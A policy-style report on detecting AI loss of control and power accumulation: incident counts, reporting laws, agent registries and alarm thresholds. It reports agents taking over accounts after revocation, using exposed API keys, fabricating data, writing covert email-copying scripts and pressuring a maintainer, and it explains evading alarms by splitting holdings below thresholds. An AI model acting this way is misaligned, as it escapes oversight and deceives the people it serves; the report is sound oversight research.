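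Evidence about deceived people is on the services where the agent contacts them. AISI told GitHub about the agent's activity, and they worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. GitHub could regularly report how many accounts it had confirmed as agents posing as people, how many users those accounts had contacted, and how many of those users did what the agents wanted. Email providers could do the same for the deceptive messages they detect. Threats sent in private would be harder to find unless the victim complained or the developer searched its transcripts.

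Platforms could automatically screen for the most harmful paid tasks. Seven simple rules, such as flagging requests to create accounts or to continue the conversation elsewhere, picked out 52 of the 303 listings in the February study, and the researchers judged only one of those harmless. The rules would probably work less well on new listings, since Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after reading these 303, and a careful poster could avoid the words that trigger them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that filters need to consider combinations of steps that look harmless separately. An agent could ask one person to photograph a building's entrance, another to find out when the guards change shift and a third to deliver a parcel there, using a different platform each time.

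## Who must report, and who counts incidents

Banks, platforms and AI companies hold most of the records that the four measures need. Outsiders see them only when somebody publicises an incident, a law requires a report or a company volunteers one. Most of these channels exist to catch sudden failures, and an AI could build a power base without causing one. Suppose that over two years a model takes over most of the admissions work at 200 hospitals, while its agents accumulate $3 million in wallets that nobody else can open. The hospitals signed valid contracts, the agents' customers chose that kind of wallet, and nobody has been harmed. A channel that recorded only break-ins like the one at Hugging Face would miss this.

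### How the Loss of Control Observatory counts

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The observatory searches X for posts in which people show an AI system acting against its user's wishes. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the prototype. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which need only be misaligned or covert. An agent that openly ignored an order to stop would count.

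The software collects posts that mention an AI system together with a word suggesting deception or an expression of shock. Each post must also include an image or a link to a shared conversation, so the researchers can see what the system wrote. A cheap language model then discards irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep any doubtful ones. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the rest, including the text in screenshots, and scores each from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires clear evidence that misaligned or covert behaviour is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake. Finally, the researchers merge posts about the same event, using the similarity of their wording and a manual check of 14 viral incidents.

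| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts kept after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Distinct incidents | 698 |

Nearly three quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more. The one incident that scored 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The agent's owner later released its instructions, which included nothing like this.

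To check the scoring, two people graded 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. That comparison slightly favors Claude, since averaging two people's scores removes some of their individual errors. The rarity of genuine incidents among the posts is a bigger problem. If Claude wrongly passed 0.2% of the posts it should have rejected, about 370 of the 895 would be false alarms, and a test on 52 posts is far too small to detect an error rate that low. Shaffer Shane and colleagues intend the scores as a guide to what deserves further investigation, and they accept that some transcripts may be fake.

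A few of the incidents resemble parts of a power base. After an operator revoked an agent's access to Discord, a chat service, the agent took over another agent's account to keep posting, and so passed a small, unplanned survival test. Another agent was supposed to fetch a verification code, but signed up for an email service for agents and began obtaining an access key for itself. When a third agent, called JARVIS, had too much work, it set up another agent without asking. The source for each incident is somebody's post, so they are better evidence that such things happen than of how often they happen.

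The observatory also found an agent managing a cryptocurrency treasury. A stranger asked it for a small sum, and it sent him tokens worth about $270,000. People noticed because the money left the treasury and the token's price crashed. If the agent had kept the tokens, nobody would have had anything to post. Staff at the 200 hospitals likewise have no reason to share a screenshot of a contract renewal.

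### Whether incidents are really increasing

The observatory found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, an increase of 4.9 times. Part of that could be due to greater use of AI or more reporting, which is easier to see if we write the count as a product:

N = T × m × r

The number of incidents counted is N = T × m × r, where T is the number of tasks that people give to AI systems, m is the share of tasks in which the system misbehaves in a relevant way, and r is the share of those cases that reach the final count. If people gave AI systems three times as many tasks and became 60% more likely to post good evidence of misbehaviour, N would be 4.8 times as high with no change in how the systems behaved.

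Shaffer Shane and colleagues provide two comparisons that bear on r. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7 times, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3 times. The incidents therefore grew nearly three times as fast as the wider discussion of AI misbehaviour, so publicity alone is unlikely to explain the increase. The comparison may be too strict, because a real rise in misbehaviour would also produce more discussion. But users may have started to post better evidence, which would raise r without affecting either comparison much.

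Neither comparison is evidence about T. Several popular agents and agent-building tools came out during those five months, including OpenClaw, which features in some of the most striking incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cannot separate wider use from a greater propensity to misbehave, because they do not know how many interactions went well. The daily counts rose far more than chance would explain, but a statistical test cannot identify the cause.

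The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the figure for June. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an anonymous summary, gives 306 incidents and an increase of 93.67%, which implies 158 in June.

However, 306 incidents in 31 days is 9.9 a day, about the same as the 10.0 a day that the observatory had found in the month to 12 March. The claim of a record depends on a slightly later period. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the Centre as finding 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. If the March figure also covers 30 days, the totals are 339 and 315. Two counts of this size would typically differ by about 26 through chance alone, so the record means little. The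 daily rate apparently fell by half between March and June before it recovered, which is a more interesting change.

A swing like that suggests that product launches and public attention strongly affect the count. Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, which gave people a new reason to post about misbehaving agents. Comparing the daily figures before and after that date would be a simple test of the publicity's effect. For a better test, developers could publish how many sessions their agents run each month, so that the observatory could report incidents per million sessions. Failing that, the observatory could ask the same thousand programmers every month what had gone wrong, whether or not they had posted about it.

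Such a panel would also reduce the observatory's bias towards software. Most of this year's cases came from developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye (2026), and the observatory counts a case only if someone notices it and posts it publicly. A hospital clerk who sees an agent do something odd may be bound by confidentiality, and may not have an X account.

### Incident databases and the problem of harm

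Older collections of AI incidents depend heavily on the news. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), less than half the number the observatory counted in July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database had captured only a small fraction of their incidents, and they suggest that journalists prefer stories with a human victim to stories about a coding agent that lied about a bug.

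MIT's *How is AI harming us?* sorts 1,600 reports from this database by risk, cause, harm and severity. That total is easy to confuse with the observatory's count of more than 1,600 incidents in 2026. The two should not be compared or added together, because the MIT collection goes back years and includes many kinds of harm unrelated to loss of control.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects media coverage automatically. The monitor lists the observatory's July figures, which cover more than 300 incidents, as a single entry with an AI-written summary. A widely reported chatbot scandal also counts as one entry. This makes the monitor a poor source for totals, though it can show what the press is covering. According to the monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

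Databases that include only harmful events have a deeper problem, because they can miss a power base that has not yet caused harm. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident*, a registry run by a security company, marks a case as realised only if a real party suffered consequences, which sensibly separates demonstrations from disasters. But an agent with sole custody of $3 million would be worrying even if it had hurt nobody. The registry can still include near misses, because it records separately how each event came to light.

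Cybersecurity agencies instead ask whether someone gained access without permission. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, recorded Anthropic's three July disclosures in its threat briefing because the models had got into other organisations' systems. Its analysts did not need to determine the models' goals. The hospitals and the wallets would not meet this test either, because somebody authorised every step.

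Other warning signs may appear only in research papers. According to Hindustan Times, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model found in December 2025 that its agents were trying to mine cryptocurrency and open hidden connections to outside servers. This was an attempt to divert computing power, in the terms used earlier. It is close to what an indicator of agents' resources should record, although there was no victim to attract a reporter.

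*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades scenarios in a way that would suit a slow accumulation better. It rates each scenario by severity, which depends on how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, which is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. Persistence is closely related to recovery time in a revocation drill. A database with a persistence field could record that an agent's wallet had done no damage so far and that nobody knew how to empty it, though the database's maintainers would first have to learn that the wallet existed.

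### What the law requires

Reporting laws could lead companies to disclose records that no journalist or user of X will see. The main ones so far are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The AI Act has one reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so the duty on general-purpose models matters more for now. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with that duty. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The RAISE Act is very similar to SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027.

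| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authorities |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Similar harms, and serious security breaches, including a model copying out its own weights | 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
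| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen weights, catastrophic harm, some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Largely as in California | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

None of these rules requires anyone to report how many critical functions depend on a model, how much money its agents control, how many users are attached to it or how many people act on its instructions. The AI Act comes closest on users, because its criteria for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk include the number of registered business users and end users. However, being a registered user is only the lowest of the four levels of attachment. The code of practice comes closest on computing power,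 because it covers models that copy out their own weights, which could then run where their developers could not stop them.

SB 53's clause on deception is the most relevant to an AI seeking power. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

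It is unclear whether the clause covers the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents evaded OpenAI's attempt to keep them separate, and the test they were taking was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI and whether this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Mythos 5's search for money to obtain a phone number is much less likely to qualify. The hospitals and the $3 million would not trigger a report, because nobody was injured or deceived.

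Short deadlines also help less than they appear to, because the clock starts only when the developer learns of an incident. If Anthropic's January case had been reportable under SB 53, a report could have met the deadline and still come about seven months after the event. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider even the EU's deadlines too slow for an emergency, when officials may need the information within hours or minutes. A two-week delay hardly matters for a holding that grows over two years, but a deadline is hard to apply to one because no particular day starts the clock.

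Outside analysts will not see most of these reports, because California exempts them from its public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary. The office must also let members of the public report incidents, so a hospital clerk or a customer locked out of a wallet could file a report. The federal government has been even less open. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House's decision not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier AI, so outsiders cannot check whether the framework considers what a model controls as well as what it can do.

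A less prominent part of SB 53 is better suited to slow changes. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months by default, whether or not an accident has happened. California could ask for the same few figures each time, such as how much computing power agents direct without human approval and how long the company would need to get its research running without its current model. Eight quarterly reports would show a two-year trend that incident reports would miss. At present each company decides what its assessment contains, and its customers have no duty to report. For customers, periodic returns like the surveys of banks or the EU's user counts are more promising than incident reports.

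### What companies disclose voluntarily

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model's abilities, its behaviour in safety tests and the precautions the company has taken. System cards are useful for estimating propensities, such as how often a model deceives people or exceeds its permissions. They provide little evidence about dependence or attachment, because a model has hardly any customers on the day of its release. GPT-4o's card, for example, would have done little to help predict the campaign to save it. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the company's risks at intervals rather than at each launch. These would be a more natural place to record how a model's holdings had changed.

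How much to trust such documents depends partly on who writes them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reproduces Robinson's argument that the problem goes deeper than particular rules, to the companies' culture. Robinson's resignation makes it more important that someone outside the company can check the published figures, though it does not show that any of them were false.

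In September, OpenAI introduced a faster procedure for publishing cases of misalignment. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc, because it often waited to publish several cases together. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any employee can now flag a case and ask for it to be published, but technical staff decide what happens next. The company can publish a case before it has fixed the problem.

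One of the first six cases bears directly on access to resources. While looking up a Californian county's earnings figures, a model found an exposed API key, a kind of password for software, and used it without authorisation. It still failed to get the figures, so it made them up. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* notes that OpenAI discovered this on 25 May. The public heard about it more than three months later. In another case, models used a software repository as a message board, much as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

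The delay may be getting shorter. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI's guess that the behaviour came from training the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in its input. No reporting law based on harm would have required this disclosure, which is a good argument for also keeping a voluntary channel. But OpenAI warns that its published cases do not indicate how often misalignment occurs. If these cases were used as a count, a company that published none would appear to have the best-behaved models, and a rise in the number might only mean that employees had become more willing to flag them.

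Embedded evaluators could reduce this reliance on what a company chooses to publish. They are outside experts who work within a developer and have continuing access to its systems and staff. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. There is little public evidence of what has happened since. In mid-November, *AI #195* (Zvi, 2026) referred to OpenAI's "new somewhat embedded evaluators", which suggests that they fall short of the original idea. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers a single investigation of its break-ins rather than continuing access.

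To detect a slow accumulation of power, embedded evaluators would need to stay long enough to compare one quarter with the next, and to see records of accounts and permissions as well as transcripts and test results. They could also ask for a revocation drill and watch it. METR's team had six days at OpenAI, which was enough to reconstruct an attack but not to follow a trend. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but that their ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Evaluators who checked only the new security measures would not close that gap.

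Even a well-placed evaluator can see inside only one company. Nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI can look up how long 200 hospitals would take to replace a model, or which customers' agents have sole custody of a wallet.

### Identifiers, logs and registries for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, considers three ways to collect this sort of information from agents' interactions with the outside world. An agent identifier shows the other party that it is dealing with an AI agent and which one. Real-time monitoring flags suspicious activity, and an activity log records what the agent received and did so that people can examine it later. Each can be more or less intrusive. For example, an identifier might reveal only that an agent is involved, or also name the underlying model and the company that deployed it.

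A second paper by Chan and colleagues, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), compares such identifiers to aircraft registration. A registration number identifies one Boeing 747 and leads to information about all the others of the same type. An agent's identifier could similarly lead from one running copy to its model and any known problems with that model. Investigators could use it to find out whom to ask about an incident, and anyone could use it to find out whom to contact to have the agent shut down. According to the paper, identifiers are most justified where AI systems make financial transactions or contact real people, which are also the settings for two of the four indicators.

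In the hospital example, each wallet would carry the identifier of the agent that uses it, and a registry would link that identifier to a model, an operator and a person able to revoke access. An analyst could then add up the wallets by model or by operator. If no such person was listed for wallets worth $3 million, the registry would show an independent holding before anyone had complained of harm. It could also show the hospitals' dependence if they had to register the model their admissions systems used and how long they would need to replace it.

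Identifiers would have to outlast individual agents. If each short-lived copy registered as a new agent with a few dollars, the registry would list thousands of tiny holdings and no large ones. Activity logs would help link the copies by showing who passed what to whom. Since agents can falsify their own records, the logs should come from the services that execute the commands or payments.

Getting agents to register is a harder problem. Hodge found that the existing public registries for agents' blockchain addresses are mostly unused. An agent with something to hide has the least reason to sign up, and somebody running an open-weight model on their own machines could leave the identifier out. Chan and colleagues expect that businesses could create an incentive by refusing service to agents that do not identify themselves. A payment company might let unidentified agents spend $100 a day and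 require an identifier above that. An agent could still pose as a person, but it would then have to deceive the payment company as well and would risk losing the account.

Complete logs would create their own dangers because they would include private details about the people agents serve, such as their purchases, illnesses and messages. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that such records could threaten privacy and concentrate power in whoever holds them. A registry for measuring power bases would need only the agent's model and operator, the size of the holding and the name of someone who can take it back, not what the money bought.

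## Combining the signs and setting alarm levels

Even a complete registry would not setthow large a holding must be before someone acts on it. Intelligence agencies have a similar problem when they watch another country's troop movements, because each movement could have an innocent explanation. IST has adapted one of their methods, Indications and Warning, to AI systems that escape human control.

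### The Indications and Warning scale

US agencies developed the method during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. Analysts agree in advance on signs that would be worrying (indicators), then look for documented cases of them (indications). Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose seven indicators for AI:

- Scheming: covertly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing aligned.
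- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable users or settings with weak oversight.
- Deception: systematically giving people false beliefs.
- Self-preserving behaviour: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining outside resources beyond what the system may have, including by manipulating people into helping.
- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but was never the intended one.
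- Model and behaviour drift: gradually losing alignment over repeated use and updates.

They also propose a scale from 0 to 5, on which "production" means real use as opposed to research or testing:

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | No indications anywhere |
| 1 (low) | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 (medium) | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator |
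| 3 (high) | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators in the same system or context, or signs of growing frequency, sophistication or coordination |
| 4 (severe) | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 (emergency) | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

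In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level. On 6 August, IST assigned the summer's incidents to Level 2 because the behaviour had moved from tests to real systems and the incidents pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

This rating looks too low by the scale's own wording. IST found two indicators in the Hugging Face intrusion (resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation) and three in the case of the agent that pressured an open-source maintainer (resource acquisition, deception and manipulation). Level 3 requires only two in the same system or context. The full table lists this as a separate condition, joined to the others by "and/or", and both incidents meet it. The executive summary of the February report omits the condition, so anyone working from the summary could more easily settle on Level 2.

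The conditions for Level 4 are separated by semicolons, which leaves unclear whether one is enough or all must hold. If one is enough, the maintainer case reaches Level 4, because three indicators converged in a single case. If all must hold, it does not, because the UK AI Security Institute found no resulting harm and a few incidents at two companies are hardly widespread. The stricter reading seems to be the intended one. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what has happened. In these cases they largely could, so Level 3 is the best fit.

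The agents were taking tests with some safeguards switched off, which IST might argue makes the incidents look more like anomalies. That is a fair reason for caution, but the scale makes no allowance for these conditions, and IST itself treated the behaviour as having occurred in deployment.

The scale is also rather coarse. According to the February report, all seven indicators had already appeared in production as well as in experiments. Isolated production incidents are enough for Level 2, so the level was arguably 2 before the summer, and a break-in by some 700 agents did not change it. The table also has no rule for lowering the level after a quiet period.

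The scale's main weakness for measuring a power base is that it grades behaviour but doesn't measure resources or supporters. A model that looks for money to get a phone number and a model that takes $3 million both show unauthorised resource acquisition. Like the reporting laws, the scale would also miss the 200 hospitals and the agents' wallets, because nobody did anything unauthorised. Yet Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect that models may "incrementally accumulate influence" across social and economic life.

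*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a general form of this failure in its list of ways oversight can break down. A controller accurately observes what a system is doing, but their idea of a threat does not cover the harm in question. A hospital's managers, for example, could know exactly how much work the model does and still see nothing to report.

### Apollo's degrees of loss of control

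*The Loss of Control Playbook*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades outcomes rather than behaviour, using three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

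Apollo's researchers arrived at these degrees by reviewing 130 works, in which they found 40 scenarios of lost control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They put the boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, which is a US government threshold for a national-level cyber event, adjusted for inflation. They then converted damage to a score between 0 and 100:

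Score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The $1.4 billion boundary scores 62, and the top of the scale is $550 trillion in damage. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios would cost $30 billion, which scores 71, so none of them counts as a deviation. Presumably all of the summer's incidents were deviations. That is consistent with a Level 3 rating under IST's wording, because an incident can combine several worrying behaviours without costing much.

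Apollo defines severity and persistence separately but plotted the scenarios using the same dollar estimate for both, so the graph contains only one measurement. A wallet that nobody can empty would score zero on both axes if it had done no damage so far. An analyst who wanted to use both dimensions for holdings would therefore need to measure persistence directly.

Apollo warns that vague definitions could lead to "crying wolf" over events that fall well short of lost control. It calls its boundaries inexact and intends them as a shared vocabulary. They are more useful for describing what an alarm is about than for deciding when to raise one.

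### Three ways to combine the measures

Suppose an analyst scores two models on each of the four measures from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst value that seems plausible:

| | Dependence | Money and computing power | Attachment | People acting for it | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Model Q | 10 | 95 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 95 |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights it is the average, so an alarm set at 40 would go off for model P but not for model Q. But low scores offset a high one. Model Q's agents may control enough money to buy whatever else they need, so their lack of devoted users doesn't make them much safer. The cap on substitutability in bank scoring similarly reduces the effect of a high score. The weights are also a matter of opinion, and an analyst who gave money 60% of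 the total weight would reverse the ranking.

The alternative is to raise the alarm whenever any one measure is extreme, say above 90. This catches model Q but misses model P, whose holdings may be more dangerous together than they look separately. A model can use money to pay people, who can rent servers in their own names, and customers who depend on the model can object when someone tries to switch it off. Using four separate limits also makes false alarms more likely. If each measure wrongly exceeds its limit in 1% of harmless cases, and the errors are independent, at least one measure will do so in 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, of those cases.

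An analyst could raise an alarm whenever one score is extreme or several are moderately high. Someone would still have to choose the limits, so a method that derives the weights from data is attractive.

Political scientists have such a method for measuring how much power a dictator personally holds. Nobody can observe this directly, so Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz built an index from things that people can observe. These include whether the leader controls major appointments in the security services and the ruling party, commands those institutions personally, and created them in the first place. The index treats personal power as a latent variable, meaning a hidden quantity that makes the visible signs more or less likely. A standard model of this kind has the form:

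P(sign) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the hidden amount of power, b is the amount at which the sign is as likely to be present as absent, and a is how sharply the sign separates weak leaders from strong ones. If a is 2 and b is 1, the sign has a 12% chance of appearing when θ is 0, 50% when θ is 1, and 88% when θ is 2. Statisticians estimate a and b for each sign using data from many countries and years, then find the θ that best fits each leader's pattern of signs. A sign that hardly distinguishes between leaders has little influence on the estimate of θ.

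Researchers can check such an index against later events. *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* (2021) uses a time-varying measure of personal rule to study when regimes start conflicts and when they collapse. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares economic growth using six measures of personal rule, eight series of GDP data and eight ways of classifying autocracies. Whenever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the shortfall was mostly in the personalist ones. Agreement across that many combinations is good evidence that the measures capture something real.

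An analyst could score every model on the market but could not check whether high scores predict anything, because there is no confirmed case of an AI with its own power base.

More fundamentally, the method finds whatever the signs have in common. That is plausibly personal power for dictators, but for AI models it would probably be popularity, since a model with more customers tends to do more critical work, spend more money, have more devoted users and direct more people. The score would then rank models by commercial success. Counting only what a model would keep if permission were withdrawn would help, but nobody collects those figures yet.

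The standard model also assumes that a sign means the same thing everywhere, but an agent with sole control of its wallet may be routine on a cryptocurrency platform and alarming in a hospital. The analyst also has to decide which agents count as one AI before calculating anything, a problem that doesn't arise with dictators because a country has only one at a time. For now, explicit limits on each measure are easier to defend because people can see and dispute them.

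### How often an alarm is right

Power bases are presumably rare, and even an accurate test for something rare produces mostly false alarms. Suppose people run a million AI deployments, of which 1 in 10,000 is truly accumulating a power base. A sign catches 95% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The share of flags that are right is:

πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of deployments that are accumulating power, h is the share of those that the sign flags, and f is the share of harmless deployments that it flags.

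| | Accumulating | Harmless | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deployments | 100 | 999,900 | – |
| One sign | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent signs | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two correlated signs | 90 | 2,000 | 4% |

Investigators who act on one sign alone would have to examine about 106 flagged deployments to find one real case. If they act only when a second, independent sign with the same error rates is also present, about half of the flagged deployments are real cases, but they miss ten of the 100 real cases instead of five.

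"Independent" here means that a false alarm on one sign doesn't make a false alarm on the other more likely. If a harmless deployment flagged by one sign has a 20% chance of setting off the other, instead of 1%, the second sign adds much less, as the last row of the table shows. Dependence and attachment could easily give false alarms together, because both are high for any popular product. *An index of personal power*, another measure of dictators, includes judicial constraints and executive corruption even though they are highly correlated, on the grounds that they still provide distinct information. That is reasonable for a score, but to confirm an alarm it is better to choose signs that would be wrong for different reasons, such as a cloud provider's record of unexplained running time and a developer's transcripts.

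All these figures depend on the guess that 1 deployment in 10,000 is accumulating. If the true rate were 1 in a million, only 0.9% of deployments showing even two independent signs would be accumulating. Nobody knows the rate, and it may change quickly as models improve.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the action is cheap. Acting makes sense when the chance that the alarm is right exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose catching a real case prevents a loss of $1 million. A $500 revocation drill is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.05%, so a single sign is enough. Suspending the deployment costs $100,000 and so requires a chance above 10%, which two signs would reach only if they were independent rather than correlated.

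### Ways to evade or distort an alarm

Once a measure has consequences, people try to improve their score on it, a tendency often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A bank that must be able to replace its AI model within a month might hire a specialist team for the annual test and dismiss it afterwards. A developer judged by how many users protest when it retires a model could make old models unpleasant to use before withdrawing them. Fewer users would protest, though they might be just as dependent on the company's other models.

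The distortion can also happen during training. If a developer trains a model until it stops setting off a particular detector, the model may have learned only to avoid detection. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments in which safety training sometimes made models better at hiding unsafe behaviour. A developer should therefore keep some indicators out of training, and an outside evaluator should hold a few that the developer has not seen.

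An agent can also evade an alarm by splitting a holding to stay below a reporting threshold. With a threshold of $10,000, it could hide $3 million in 400 wallets of $7,500 each. Random checks help when the analyst cannot tell which wallets belong together. If an inspector examines 1% of the wallets below the threshold, the chance of picking at least one of the 400 is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. With only ten wallets, it would be under 10%. Splitting the money among more wallets therefore makes it easier to find some of it, although finding one suspicious wallet does not automatically lead investigators to the others.

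Familiarity can also make an alarm less effective. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a controller who trusts a system so much, because of its good record, that they no longer examine its output. People who answer repeated false alarms are similarly likely to stop checking them.

### Whether the warning would come too late

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky considers the objection that people would notice an AI takeover coming and stop it. He expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which people start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance to coordinate and win. Until then, most of them avoid isolated attacks that would fail. AI systems with hostile goals would likewise mostly behave well while their numbers and resources grew. There might be scattered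 incidents, but none that made the world stop using AI.

If Karnofsky is right, a scale based on behaviour could stay at Level 2 or 3 until shortly before a disaster. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues similarly acknowledge that dangerous systems may already be in use at scale by Level 4, and that AI systems can act faster than people can respond.

The best reply is that the comparison concerns intentions, which can change overnight, while much of what a rebellion needs takes time to gather. A government that cannot tell who is loyal can still limit how many weapons leave its armouries. Similarly, a developer that knows nothing about a model's goals can limit how much money its agents control, and a regulator can require hospitals to keep a substitute for the model ready. These measures would work equally well against a hostile system, a person secretly directing the system, and an accident.

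Apollo's *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI system has enough capabilities, resources, permissions and opportunities to act that a single malfunction could lead to serious loss of control. This state can exist before anything bad has happened. Apollo recommends avoiding or delaying it by giving each system only the permissions and opportunities that its task requires, especially in critical infrastructure, defence and AI research.

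How low the limit must be depends on how fast the holding grows and how long a response takes. If a holding doubles every d months, and would become dangerous at a size D, an alarm that leaves L months to respond has to go off at:

A = D / 2^(L/d)

Suppose it would be dangerous for AI agents to have sole custody of $100 million, the total they hold doubles every four months, and a response takes a year. The alarm should go off at $12.5 million. If the figures are published only once a year, the total could pass that level just after publication and go unnoticed for almost 12 months, so the alarm would have to be set at about $1.6 million. More frequent measurement allows higher alarm levels, which companies would accept more easily. The $100 million is the least certain of these numbers, since nobody has good evidence for what amount would be dangerous.

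Computing power can change hands almost instantly. The several hundred million copies Karnofsky describes could start work as soon as training ended, so a limit on copies would need to be in place beforehand. Apollo's state of vulnerability also includes resources that a system could acquire by its own efforts, which records of its present holdings would not show. Estimating these resources requires tests of ability, such as the UK AI Security Institute's tests of self-replication.

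Limits also have to hold under commercial pressure. Apollo expects companies and governments to have growing reasons to give AI systems wider permissions in more critical settings. If every competitor raises its agents' budgets, a firm that keeps a low limit may lose business, and it will be tempted to treat the limit as out of date. An industry-wide limit would be easier to keep.

### What each alarm should trigger

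IST intends its levels to help policymakers decide when to intervene, but the February report leaves detailed countermeasures to later publications. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out responses and deliberately leaves out detection. Its framework is for catastrophic incidents and separates accidents from cases where an AI intentionally undermines human control.

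For accidents, which in this framework include gradual overdependence on AI, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers. These are automatic interventions that people prepare in advance and can quickly reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. An intelligent adversary would adapt to a fixed rule, so deliberate cases call for planned escalation under human authority. The mildest measures include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. Stronger ones cut off networks and computing power, and the most extreme shut down power supplies and other critical infrastructure.

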